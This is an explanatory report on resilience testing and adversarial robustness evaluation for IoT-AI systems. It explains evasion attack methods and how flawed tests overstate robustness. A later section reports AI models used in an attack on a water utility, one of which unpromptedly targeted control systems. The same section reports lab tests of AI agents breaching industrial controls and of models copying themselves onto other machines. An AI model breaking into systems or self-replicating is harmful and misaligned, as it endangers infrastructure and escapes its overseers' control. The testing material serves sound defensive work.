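# Resilience testing and adversarial robustness evaluation in the development of IoT-AI systems

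## What is an IoT-AI system, and what would make it resilient?

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of objects that contain a small computer and a network connection, such as thermostats, doorbells, water meters and factory pumps. An IoT-AI system connects such devices and uses a machine-learning model to interpret data or make decisions. Examples include a doorbell camera that recognises people, a vibration sensor that predicts when a bearing will fail, and a monitor that searches network traffic for intrusions.

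Developers usually judge the model in such a system by its accuracy on test data. In resilience testing, the tester also deliberately causes attacks and failures, then observes whether the system keeps doing its essential work and how it recovers. Adversarial robustness evaluation is narrower, because the tester only alters the model's inputs, within stated limits, and counts how often the model still gets them right.

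### One event at the door

One example of an IoT-AI system is a battery-powered doorbell camera with a person detector on the device, a phone app, and a cloud service that links the two. For most of the day, only the camera's motion sensor stays on, because recording continuously would soon drain the battery. Moosmann, Mayer and colleagues (2026) built a small vision device that works this way in *An Energy-Proportional Multimodal and Context-Aware Vision IoT Node*. To wake the device, a low-power imager groups its pixels into nine zones and switches one electrical line when the light in a zone changes.

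When someone walks up the path, the line switches and the firmware (the software stored on a device that runs its hardware) starts the main camera, takes a picture and passes it to the model. The model returns a box around each object it finds, with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the maker sets the threshold at 0.6, the device accepts a "person" scored 0.85 but ignores one scored 0.3. In the device that Moosmann and colleagues built, the detector recognizes 80 kinds of object, and the whole cycle from picture to radio report uses 28.7 millijoules of energy.

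A home doorbell sends a video clip over Wi-Fi to the router and on to the maker's cloud service, which stores it and sends a notification to the owner's phone. The owner may look, talk through the speaker, or tap a button that opens a smart lock. The lock is an actuator, a part that turns a command into physical movement.

Designs differ in where the model runs. *Internet of Things (IoT) Based Video Analytics* (2021) describes a doorbell in which a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, joins 70 to 80 frames into a video, which a cloud service searches for people. According to Google's *11 things to love about the new Nest Cam and Doorbell*, the company's first battery-powered doorbell instead recognises people, packages, animals and vehicles on the device, with a model trained on 40 million images. If the connection drops, only a detector on the device keeps working.

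### What can go wrong along the way

Each point on that path is open to attack, and each can also fail with no attacker involved.

| Point | Attack | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Motion sensor and camera | Someone covers or dazzles the lens | Frost, darkness or a spider's web blocks the view |
| Firmware | An intruder uses a software flaw to take control | A bug freezes the device, or an update stops halfway |
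| On-device model | A visitor wears a pattern designed to defeat the detector | A visitor looks unlike anyone in the training images |
| Radio link | A burglar jams the Wi-Fi | The router restarts, or a neighbour's network interferes |
| Cloud service | An intruder uploads false video or steals recordings | The hosting company has an outage |
| App | An attacker extracts a secret key from the app's code | The phone delays the notification to save power |
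| Lock | A forged command opens it | The motor jams |

Products on sale have suffered from several of these. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Watch out — TP-Link Tapo Camera vulnerabilities could let hackers spy inside homes*, reported two flaws in a popular line of home cameras and urged owners to install the patch. *Unleashing IoT Security* (2023), a survey of such cases, reports the security company Bitdefender's finding that the Ring Video Doorbell Pro leaked the home's Wi-Fi credentials during setup because the setup ran over an open network.

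*Securing Cloud-Based Internet of Things* (2024) lists smart cameras that have fixed passwords in their code, send video unencrypted, or upload to the cloud without authentication. The last flaw lets an attacker add videos by constructing the right web address. If the system's detector runs in the cloud, this affects its results as well as the owner's privacy, because the false video becomes the model's input. Even a detector that makes no mistakes will report a person who appears in that video but was never at the door.

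A flaw in one app or cloud service can also expose several products. *Beware of the App!* (2019) examined the phone apps that control smart devices and found that 96 devices shared 32 apps. Some apps, including the one for Nest, sent all their communication through the cloud service. This protects against an attacker on the home network, but it lets the service read the commands, and someone who broke into the service could reach devices from anywhere.

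An attack on a doorbell's radio link can look much like an accidental outage, since in both cases the doorbell sends messages and gets no answer. In a *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), a member of the US Federal Communications Commission wrote that criminals had already used Wi-Fi jammers to disrupt security cameras during burglaries, although American law bans the sale and use of jammers. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud business left users reporting that their Ring doorbells did not work, according to PBS's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services*. An outage comes at random and will mostly pass while nobody is at the door, whereas a burglar turns on the jammer during the break-in, when the camera is needed.

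An attack and an accident can also happen at the same time. *A Review of Resilient IoT Systems* (Alotaibi, 2025) calls this a hybrid stressor and finds that researchers have paid it little attention, since most studies cover a single layer of the system or a single kind of threat. The review also stresses that problems in one layer spread to adjacent layers, as when a poor network connection deprives a model of data.

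### How a doorbell differs from a server

Unlike a server in a data centre, a small connected device does not have gigabytes of memory, mains power, a locked door or staff who can update it the same day.

Memory is the tightest limit. *HyperCam* (2025) describes a low-power camera built around a microcontroller, a complete small computer on one chip, with 736 kilobytes of working memory and 2 megabytes of permanent storage. The camera takes greyscale images of 160 by 120 pixels. An uncompressed full-HD colour picture would not fit, because it takes about 6 megabytes. A detector the size of the one Moosmann and colleagues use would not fit either. It has about a million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which fill 4 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each. Developers therefore use quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at low precision, often as 8-bit integers. Even with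 quantisation, Moosmann and colleagues had to add 64 megabytes of external working memory to run their network.

Power is also scarce, and an attacker can waste it. The device of Moosmann and colleagues draws 222 microwatts while it waits and 63.4 milliwatts while it works, nearly 300 times as much. If it works 1% of the time, it draws about 0.85 milliwatts on average, and its 1.85-watt-hour battery lasts three months. A flapping flag that kept it working 10% of the time would cut the battery life to about 12 days. An attacker with a moving object and no access to the software could keep the device awake continuously, which would empty the battery in little more than a day.

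The device is also mounted where strangers can reach it. *Unleashing IoT Security* describes how researchers opened a Dropcam, a home video camera, and found a debugging port on the circuit board. They used the port to gain full control of the camera, then found outdated software components that attackers could exploit remotely. An attacker with physical access to one unit can thus find a way into every unit of the same model.

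Old components are a common problem because these devices stay in service for years and their makers build the firmware partly from third-party code. Underhill (2026), in *Wansview IoT Camera Flaw Exposes Supply Chain Security Risks*, reported on a camera with decades-old software flaws. Such flaws are harder to fix than on a server because the maker has to deliver the update over a home network to a device with little spare storage. If the battery dies during the update, the doorbell may be unable to start.

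### Attacks on the model

A machine-learning model goes through two stages, training and inference. In training, a program adjusts the model's parameters until its answers on a set of labelled examples are mostly right. In inference, the trained model produces answers for new inputs, as the doorbell does each time someone approaches. Between the two stages, developers measure clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. A detector that labels 960 of 1,000 test photographs correctly has a clean accuracy of 96%. This figure does not distinguish between missing a person and raising a false alarm over a shrub, although the two errors have very different consequences.

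The usual reference for attacks on models is AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model describes these goals, capabilities and knowledge for one product. For the doorbell, one threat model might describe a burglar who wants to reach the door without setting off a person alert, knows the brand, and can choose what to wear but cannot touch the device. Another might describe a rival company that wants to copy the detector and can buy as many doorbells as it likes. Testing the doorbell against the burglar gives the maker almost no evidence about how well it would resist the rival.

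In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at inference time so that the model produces a wrong output; the altered input is called an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training data or model updates to change what the model learns, for instance to make the detector ignore anyone carrying a certain symbol. In model extraction, the attacker works out a model's structure or parameters, often by sending it many inputs and recording the outputs. Denial of service makes the system slow or unavailable. Vassilev and colleagues include in this category the energy-latency attack, which uses inputs that make the model take far more time and energy than usual. Physical tampering is interfering with the device or its surroundings by hand.

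The taxonomy covers only part of this list. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform the model runs on to conventional cybersecurity, and omit failures that involve no attacker. A doorbell maker who used only AI 100-2 would consider adversarial patterns and poisoned images but miss the debugging port, the jammer and the cloud outage.

An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their ability. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Someone who buys a doorbell, walks past it in different coats and notes when the phone buzzes is making a black-box attack. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical. They write that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and that testers use them mainly to find out how a system performs in the worst case. That seems right for a model on a server, but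 full knowledge is a more plausible assumption for a model inside a product that anyone can buy and open. An attacker with the kind of control the Dropcam researchers gained could try to copy the model from the device's storage. Many real attackers will have partial knowledge, which the taxonomy calls gray-box. They may know which published design the maker started from, for example, but not the parameters.

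### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is the ability to keep working correctly under disturbances of a stated kind and size. Alotaibi gives the example of a smart-home program that combines readings from several sensors and tolerates the loss of up to 10% of the data packets they send. Its estimates are unaffected at 5% loss and still acceptable at 10%, but the designer makes no guarantee about how it performs at 30%.

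Resilience is the ability to maintain essential functions during an attack or failure and to recover afterwards. Alotaibi's example is an intrusion detector, software that classifies network traffic as normal or malicious. An attack lowers its accuracy, then the system adapts, perhaps by switching to a backup mode or a second data source, and its accuracy recovers. Engineers plot this fall and recovery over time as a resilience curve. The detector was resilient because it recovered, but it was not robust to the attack because its performance fell. The smart-home program could be robust without being resilient if it withstood every loss up to its limit but could not recover from a larger one.

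Official definitions vary, and the differences affect what a tester can check. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the agency is now revising, includes good behaviour in unanticipated uses in its definition of robustness. That is a sensible goal, but nobody can set a pass mark for conditions nobody has thought of, which is the reason for the words "of a stated kind and size". One definition of resilience in NIST's online glossary requires an information system to keep operating under attack, "even if in a degraded or debilitated state", and then to restore its essential functions rapidly. Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, merged several NIST definitions into one for AI systems and kept a further element, preparation before anything goes wrong.

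Whether a system is resilient depends on which functions count as essential, and someone has to decide that. Google's *Learn how Nest cameras store recorded video* explains that a camera or doorbell that loses its connection saves events in its own memory and uploads them when it reconnects, though a device that has lost all power records nothing. This design is resilient to a jammer if the essential function is to preserve evidence, but not if it is to warn the owner while the burglar is still at the door, because the warning arrives only after the jamming stops.

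Alotaibi describes a further goal, antifragility, which means that a system improves because of stress. An intrusion detector that retrains on the traffic from each real attack would be an example. However, an attacker who knows that the detector learns from attacks can stage one to poison it.

### The stages of development

Vassilev and colleagues divide a predictive model's life cycle into training and deployment. A product that contains a model goes through more stages, and each introduces different weaknesses.

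In the requirements stage, the doorbell's maker decides what the product must do, which functions are essential and which attackers to take seriously. During design, the maker decides where the model will run, which chip to buy and what the doorbell should do when it loses its connection. The team then collects training and test images, which gives attackers their first chance to poison the data. The prototype is the first working version, often with the model still running on a developer's computer. During integration, the team joins the model, firmware, radio, cloud service and app into one system, and faults appear that no part had on its own. At release, the maker commits to a version and ships it. Operation is the longest stage, because the doorbell stays in use for years while the maker issues updates and attackers keep learning.

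Changes get harder as development proceeds. A developer can change the detector in a prototype in an afternoon, but a chip with too little memory for a safer update method stays in every doorbell already sold. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* recommends starting work on safety as early as possible, with planning and design.

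## Why test a prototype under attack if it is already accurate?

Clean accuracy is an average over inputs that resemble the training data, but an attacker has no reason to supply such inputs. If a burglar discovers that the doorbell's detector misses anyone behind a large umbrella, the burglar will bring one every time. The detector is then useless against that burglar, although its clean accuracy is still 96%.

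Let f be the model, x an input, y its correct label and δ a change to the input. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs for which f(x) = y. An answer is fully robust only if f(x + δ) = y for every change δ within the perturbation budget ε, the largest change that the test allows. Testers cannot try every change, so they run an attack that searches for a harmful one and report the share of inputs that the model still gets right as its robust accuracy. A better search can lower that figure. Clean accuracy does not show how far accuracy will fall under attack, because it counts an answer that is barely right the same as one that is right by a wide margin.

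### The most accurate detector lost 73 points

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy for intrusion detectors. Their data set holds 1.2 million flows from a network of IoT devices. A flow summarizes one exchange between two machines, using numbers such as its duration and packet sizes. Each flow is labeled as benign or as one of 11 kinds of attack.

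The team trained three models on 80% of the flows and tested them on the rest. The first was a random forest, in which at least 100 decision trees vote on the answer. Each tree classifies a flow through a series of threshold tests, such as whether it lasted more than two seconds. The second was a neural network that the paper calls convolutional, although its six hidden layers are all fully connected. The third was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), designed for sequences.

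Even before the convolutional network itself was attacked, it performed poorly on UDP floods, in which an attacker swamps a device with packets. Its F1 score on these floods was only 0.34, although its clean accuracy was 99.06%. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most attacks and raises few false alarms. Only 142 of the 246,283 flows in the test set were UDP floods, too few to have much effect on overall accuracy.

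The team then altered the test flows with two attacks, a fast one that takes a single step and a stronger one that takes 40. They had rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, so ε = 0.01 lets an attack change each feature by at most a hundredth of its standard deviation.

| Attack | ε | Random forest | "Convolutional" network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.98% | 99.06% | 99.36% |
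| One step | 0.01 | 26.8% | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 40 steps | 0.01 | 26.9% | 85.4% | 68.6% |
| One step | 0.1 | 26.6% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| 40 steps | 0.1 | 28.0% | 28.7% | 29.6% |

A developer who chose by clean accuracy would have picked the forest, which lost 73 points at the smallest budget. Its remaining accuracy is close to 26.9%, the share of benign flows in the test set, so it was probably labelling almost everything benign. Its F1 score of 0.12 is consistent with that. An operator who relied on it would have seen few alerts during an attack.

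Raj and colleagues recommend the convolutional network for real deployments, but the table supports this only for small changes to the input. The network's accuracy falls from 95.5% to 85.4% under the stronger attack, and at ε = 0.1 that attack leaves all three models about equally inaccurate.

The choice of features may partly explain both the forest's high clean accuracy and its drop under attack. The 30 features include the flow's ID, port numbers and timestamp. Researchers who record attacks in a laboratory launch each one at a set time, so a model can learn when the attacks happened instead of what they look like. If the recording were spread evenly over five days, a hundredth of a standard deviation on the timestamp would be about 21 minutes, which could be enough to move a flow from the time of one attack to the time of another. Without these features, the forest might have had a lower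 clean accuracy and a smaller drop.

The attacks also changed features rather than real packets. Because they raise or lower each feature separately, they can produce a flow whose average packet is longer than its longest one, which is impossible in real traffic. The paper first describes the changes as ones an attacker could plausibly make, but later acknowledges as a limitation that they result in broken packets. The 26.8% is therefore better evidence about the model than about what would happen on a network.

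The forest was tested differently from the other models because its thresholds provide no gradient, the slope an attack uses to decide how to change each number. The team instead built altered flows to fool the convolutional network and gave the same flows to the forest. Under the one-step attack at ε = 0.01, the network classified 95.5% of these flows correctly and the forest only 26.8%, even though the attack was aimed at the network. The paper also reports that the convolutional network coped best with random noise. Together, these results suggest that the forest failed on almost any small change, including changes that no attacker had aimed at it, so ordinary drift in a customer's traffic might be enough to make it misclassify flows.

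### The same detectors on another network

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, studied a failure that doesn't require an attacker. They trained four detectors (a decision tree, a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network and an LSTM) on traffic from one industrial IoT test bed, then ran them unchanged on recordings from two other networks. Each detector takes up less than 8 kilobytes, so it would fit on almost any device.

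All four had an F1 of about 0.97 on the network they came from. They scored between 0.18 and 0.28 on Gotham, a data set from 104 IoT devices, and between 0.09 and 0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, a data set from an industrial control test bed.

Most of these F1 scores are no better than that of a rule that flags every flow as an attack. If attacks make up a share s of the traffic, the rule's F1 is 2s/(1 + s), which is 0.19 on Gotham, where s is 10.6%, and 0.14 on WUSTL, where s is 7.3%. None of the four detectors beat the rule on WUSTL, and only the feed-forward network and the LSTM beat it on Gotham. The decision tree caught 97.6% of the attacks on WUSTL, but only by flagging about 99% of all traffic.

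Hakim and colleagues traced much of the failure to a shortcut. The most influential feature in the tree was whether a flow had no destination port. That was true of 40.5% of the attack traffic in the training data, but of only 0.42% on Gotham and 0.09% on WUSTL. The team had expected trouble with ports and replaced the exact port numbers with four broad groups, but the models came to depend on the groups instead. Missing data may account for some of the drop on WUSTL, whose records lack four of the 16 features.

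When the team added 14,805 labelled flows from Gotham to the tree's training data, its F1 on Gotham rose from 0.17 to 0.64. The convolutional network did not improve with any amount of new data they tried.

A black-box attack on a sample of 100 flows from the original network then lowered the accuracy of the tree and the convolutional network by about 0.45. The accuracy of the feed-forward network and the LSTM fell by 0.88, to 0.06. These two had transferred best to Gotham, so a good result on a second network cannot replace an attack test.

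The paper goes further and calls the two properties unrelated. Four models and one run of the attack are weak evidence for that claim, and on WUSTL the tree transferred best and was also one of the more robust models.

### Why the two studies disagree about trees

The tree-based model was the most fragile in one study and among the most robust in the other. The features probably explain most of the difference. Raj and colleagues used many continuous features, and a deep tree can set a threshold very close to a real flow's value, so a tiny change moves the flow across it.

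Hakim and colleagues used only features that are 0 or 1, and tree-building software normally puts the threshold between them at 0.5. Hakim's group also rescaled the features, which made the distance from either value to the threshold 0.5/σ, where σ is the feature's standard deviation. Because σ cannot exceed 0.5 for such features, the distance is at least 1. The largest budget that Raj and colleagues tried was 0.1, so an attack within that budget could not have changed any of the predictions of Hakim's tree.

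The models and attacks differed as well. One study tested a forest of 100 or 200 trees, using flows built to fool a different model. The other directly attacked a single tree with at most ten levels and reported no limit on the size of the changes. Neither result supports a general rule about tree-based models. To find out how well a particular one withstands attack, a developer has to attack that model with the features it will use in the product.

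### When attacks are rare

Accuracy is also a poor guide because most traffic is harmless. Suppose a network monitor sees 100,000 flows, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 95% of the attacks (its recall) and raises a false alarm on 1% of the benign flows. The monitor therefore raises 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 95/1,094, or 8.7%.

The monitor is 99.0% accurate, but an operator would have to check between 11 and 12 alarms for each attack found. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be more accurate, at 99.9%.

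With recall r, false-alarm rate f and attack share s, the general formula is:

precision = rs / (rs + f(1 − s))

For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%.

Suppose an attacker learns to disguise the traffic and recall drops from 95% to 20%. The monitor misses 75 more attacks, but its accuracy only falls from 99.00% to 98.92%, so a team that watched accuracy alone would hardly notice.

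Hakim and colleagues tested four detectors on WUSTL, where attacks made up 7.3% of the traffic, and found precision between 5.0% and 7.2%. When they used a sample with a larger share of attacks, as many earlier studies did, F1 rose from about 0.1 to between 0.39 and 0.53. With that sample, the tree also seemed to do far better on WUSTL than on Gotham, but with the natural mix it did worse on WUSTL. A test meant to predict performance in service therefore needs a realistic share of attacks.

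### Who attacks connected devices?

People attack connected equipment, and some now use AI to do it. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report on operational technology (OT), the computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery, says attackers are using AI to find vulnerabilities, compromise devices and target industrial controllers. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), the coalition cites warnings from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, about AI-generated scripts. Those scripts exploit old weaknesses, such as outdated software and devices that anyone can reach from the internet.

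Claw Times summarised an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos of a January 2026 attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and also used OpenAI's GPT models. Claude identified the industrial control systems as a valuable target without being told to look for them. The attackers then tried to guess passwords but failed, and they breached no control system.

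AI models have gone further in laboratories. In October 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen tested them on industrial equipment in an isolated lab. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the control network. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, adds that they manipulated physical equipment. The tests show that the models can do this, but give little indication of how often anyone will use them this way on a working plant.

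Booz Allen also has a commercial interest. On the day it published an earlier report, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which tested 18 models on breaking into networks, it launched a product to defend against autonomous attacks (Booz Allen, 2026). But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body, has found a similar trend. It tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system and a 32-step attack on a company network. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance kept rising as the models got more computing time, with no plateau.

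Anthropic's October 2026 warning is mostly a forecast. It said that small AI models may be months away from being able to copy themselves onto small devices, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). The likely hosts include insecure appliances and Android TV boxes, according to Emirates 24|7's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Anthropic expects such a program to spread slowly, doubling over days, but to figure out how unfamiliar devices work on its own. Anthropic's own experiment ran into significant difficulties, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic warns small AI models could self-replicate through IoT devices* (2026).

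In tests by Palisade Research, models have already copied themselves between larger computers by breaking into a vulnerable machine, then installing and starting a copy there. A model with 27 billion parameters, running on a single data-centre processor, succeeded in 33% of attempts. Even at 4 bits per parameter, that model fills 13.5 gigabytes, about 200 times the external memory that Moosmann and colleagues added to their vision device. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes security experts who said that transferring larger models would create a lot of suspicious traffic on a monitored network. Home networks are usually unmonitored, but a doorbell still has far too little memory to host such a model. A TV box with several gigabytes of memory could more plausibly host a smaller one.

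### The objection that real attackers use simpler means

None of these reports describes an attacker altering an input to fool a device's own machine-learning model. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that this is normal. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuse, and found no real incident caused by an adversarial example.

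They also obtained data on some 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. The great majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers had known for decades. They argue that attackers have an economic reason to take the easiest route to their goal, and that a company should prepare first for the most likely attacks.

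The objection is even stronger for intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see such a detector's gradients or query it freely, and that its features constrain one another. The paper considers simple changes made without knowledge of the model to be the most practical threat. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticizes earlier reviews for ignoring that modern models change over time. An attack prepared against one version of a detector may therefore fail against a later version.

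However, this evidence can miss the most successful attacks. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector could not classify confidently, so a page that fooled it completely would have passed as harmless without an analyst seeing it. Incident databases also omit attacks that go undetected, such as when the doorbell fails to detect a burglar. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

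The argument about access is also weaker for a doorbell than for a network monitor, because a buyer can test the doorbell in private and its model may not change for months. An attacker doesn't need gradients to search for changes that fool the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best one and repeats.

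The effort an attack takes can also change. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that human skill is a large part of that effort. They studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. If AI models can supply that knowledge, evading a detector will get easier, although the attacks reported so far in 2026 have targeted passwords and old software.

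The objection is therefore a good reason to change the order of the tests. A doorbell maker should begin with what a burglar or a criminal group would try first: covering the lens, jamming the Wi-Fi, guessing passwords and exploiting outdated components. It should then test umbrellas, hoods and other disguises that need no knowledge of the model, followed by a black-box search using a doorbell bought from a shop.

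Gradient attacks can come last in that order of likelihood, but developers have little reason to skip them. They already have the model and its gradients, so the test takes little effort. On a prototype, the remedy can also be quick. The slowest of Hakim and colleagues' four detectors took 85 seconds to train.

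## How is a model's robustness to attack measured?

To measure a model's performance under attack, a tester has to look for the worst input an attacker could supply, which random testing rarely finds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing that failure, but an attacker who knows where to look needs only one try. Robust accuracy counts only the answers that stay correct under every change within the budget ε, so testers run programs that search for a change that makes the answer wrong.

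Testers check whether a change fits the budget by measuring it with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. The L∞ norm is the largest change, ignoring sign. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes three pixels by 0.03, −0.04 and 0, the L∞ norm is 0.04 and the L2 norm is 0.05.

The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as birds and trucks, with an L∞ limit (ε) of 8/255. The attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. Another common test allows an L2 change of up to 0.5. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. But under the L2 test an attacker can change a single value by 0.5, which the L∞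 test forbids. A robust accuracy therefore means little unless the tester also states the norm and ε.

### A model small enough to attack by hand

Suppose a model computes a score by adding three features with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and answers "person" if the score is above zero. For one visitor the score is 0.3. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε lowers the first, raises the second and lowers the third. These changes reduce the score by 2ε, ε and 0.5ε, or 3.5ε in total. The answer flips when ε reaches 0.3/3.5, or about 0.086.

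With an L2 budget, the attacker moves the score furthest by changing each feature in proportion to its weight. The score then moves by ε√(2² + 1² + 0.5²), or 2.29ε, and the answer flips once ε exceeds 0.131.

The same arithmetic explains why pictures are so easy to attack. A greyscale picture of 160 by 120 pixels has 19,200 values. Nobody would notice a shift of 8/255 in any one pixel, but if the weights have an average size of 0.01 and every shift pushes the score the same way, together they move it by about 6.

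### Attacks that use the gradient

A neural network is not linear, but close to any given input it behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) relies on this. The tester computes the loss L, a number that is large when the model is wrong, and finds out for each input value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. FGSM then moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction:

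x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the input in one step, using one gradient computation. The most harmful direction can change along the way, so one big step often fails to find an input that fools the model. Carlini and colleagues warn against using FGSM alone because its inventors never meant it as a strong test.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

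1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient there and move each value by a small amount α in the harmful direction.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe FGSM and PGD with one formula, in which FGSM takes one step and PGD takes several. In training, they run PGD for 10 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Four steps in one direction from the original image reach the edge of that budget, so the other six can adjust the perturbation. Testing needs more steps because, according to Carlini and colleagues, attacks on ordinary image sets usually stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps.

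### Attacks that only see the answers

A black-box attacker can't use the model's gradients, but can still search for an adversarial image by querying the model. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a search that needs only the model's scores for each class. It first covers the image with vertical stripes, one pixel wide, in which each colour channel is ε brighter or darker than in the original. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts the colour channels inside it to ε above or below their original values, and queries the model. The attack keeps the square only if the correct class's lead has shrunk. The squares get smaller as the search continues, and it stops when the predicted label changes.

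On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with no defence, the attack succeeded on every picture the model had classified correctly. It needed 73 queries on average, but 11 or fewer for half of the pictures. On another classifier the median was one query, so the stripes alone often fooled it.

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2019, needs only the model's final label. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and uses binary search to move it towards the original until it is just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. It then tries many small random changes and uses their labels to estimate the direction that leads away from the boundary. It takes a step in that direction, then returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original. Each label carries little information, so such attacks make many more queries than a score-based search.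 Carlini and colleagues write that more than 100,000 queries are not unusual for black-box attacks.

A burglar testing attacks on a store-bought doorbell sees only whether it sends an alert to the phone. At one query every 30 seconds, 10,000 queries would take about three and a half days and 100,000 would take about five weeks. Someone who extracted the model from the device could run the same queries much faster on a computer.

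An attacker can also prepare harmful inputs on a similar model or on a surrogate model, which is a copy trained on the target's answers. This is called a transfer attack, and it can work because inputs that fool one model often fool another.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | The model's parameters | 1 gradient computation |
| PGD | The model's parameters | Usually 100 to 1,000 gradient computations in a test |
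| Square Attack | The score for each class | From one query to several thousand |
| HopSkipJump | The label | More queries than a score-based search |
| Transfer | A similar model | No search on the target itself |

### Accuracy against attack strength

A single robust accuracy describes one budget. Testers learn more if they repeat the attack at several values of ε and plot the results. The curve starts at the clean accuracy when ε = 0 and can never rise, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. It must eventually fall to the level of guessing or below. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, for instance, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

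These rules help a tester catch mistakes. Raj and colleagues' results for a random forest break one of them. Under the 40-step attack, the forest's accuracy rose slightly when ε grew tenfold, because the team had aimed the attack at a different model. The forest's robust accuracy at the larger budget is at most 26.6%, the lowest accuracy measured at either budget.

Using the curve also reduces the risk of choosing a model because it does well at a single attack budget. In the same study, the "convolutional" network outperformed the LSTM at the smaller budget but not at the larger one.

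### How a test can make a model look better than it is

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's strength, and the tester will then report too high a robust accuracy. One common reason is gradient masking, where the model looks robust only because gradient-based attacks cannot get useful gradients from it. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist L∞ changes and tested it against L2 changes with a budget of 2.5. Its accuracy was 69.2% under PGD with one random start, 36.0% under PGD with 100 starts, and 2.4% under the Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

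Overconfidence can cause gradient masking. PGD commonly uses the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as the model's probability for the correct class approaches 1. If the correct class leads every other by 110 points before the model converts its scores to probabilities, the others get a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient disappears and PGD stays at its starting point, even though pictures that would fool the model still exist.

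Some designers have treated gradient masking as protection. *Testing the limits* (Zarras, 2025) lists it among the methods for defending a model. It would help only against attackers who rely on gradients and do not know about the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider testing against such attackers to be of very little use.

They ask instead for adaptive attacks, which a tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Suppose the doorbell's maker rounds each pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the detector sees it. Most small changes disappear in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD fails. (Quantising the model itself can have a similar effect.) An adaptive attacker keeps the rounding when computing the detector's answer but leaves it out when computing the gradient. This gives the attack a direction to follow, so the maker can find out whether rounding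 removed the weakness or only hid it.

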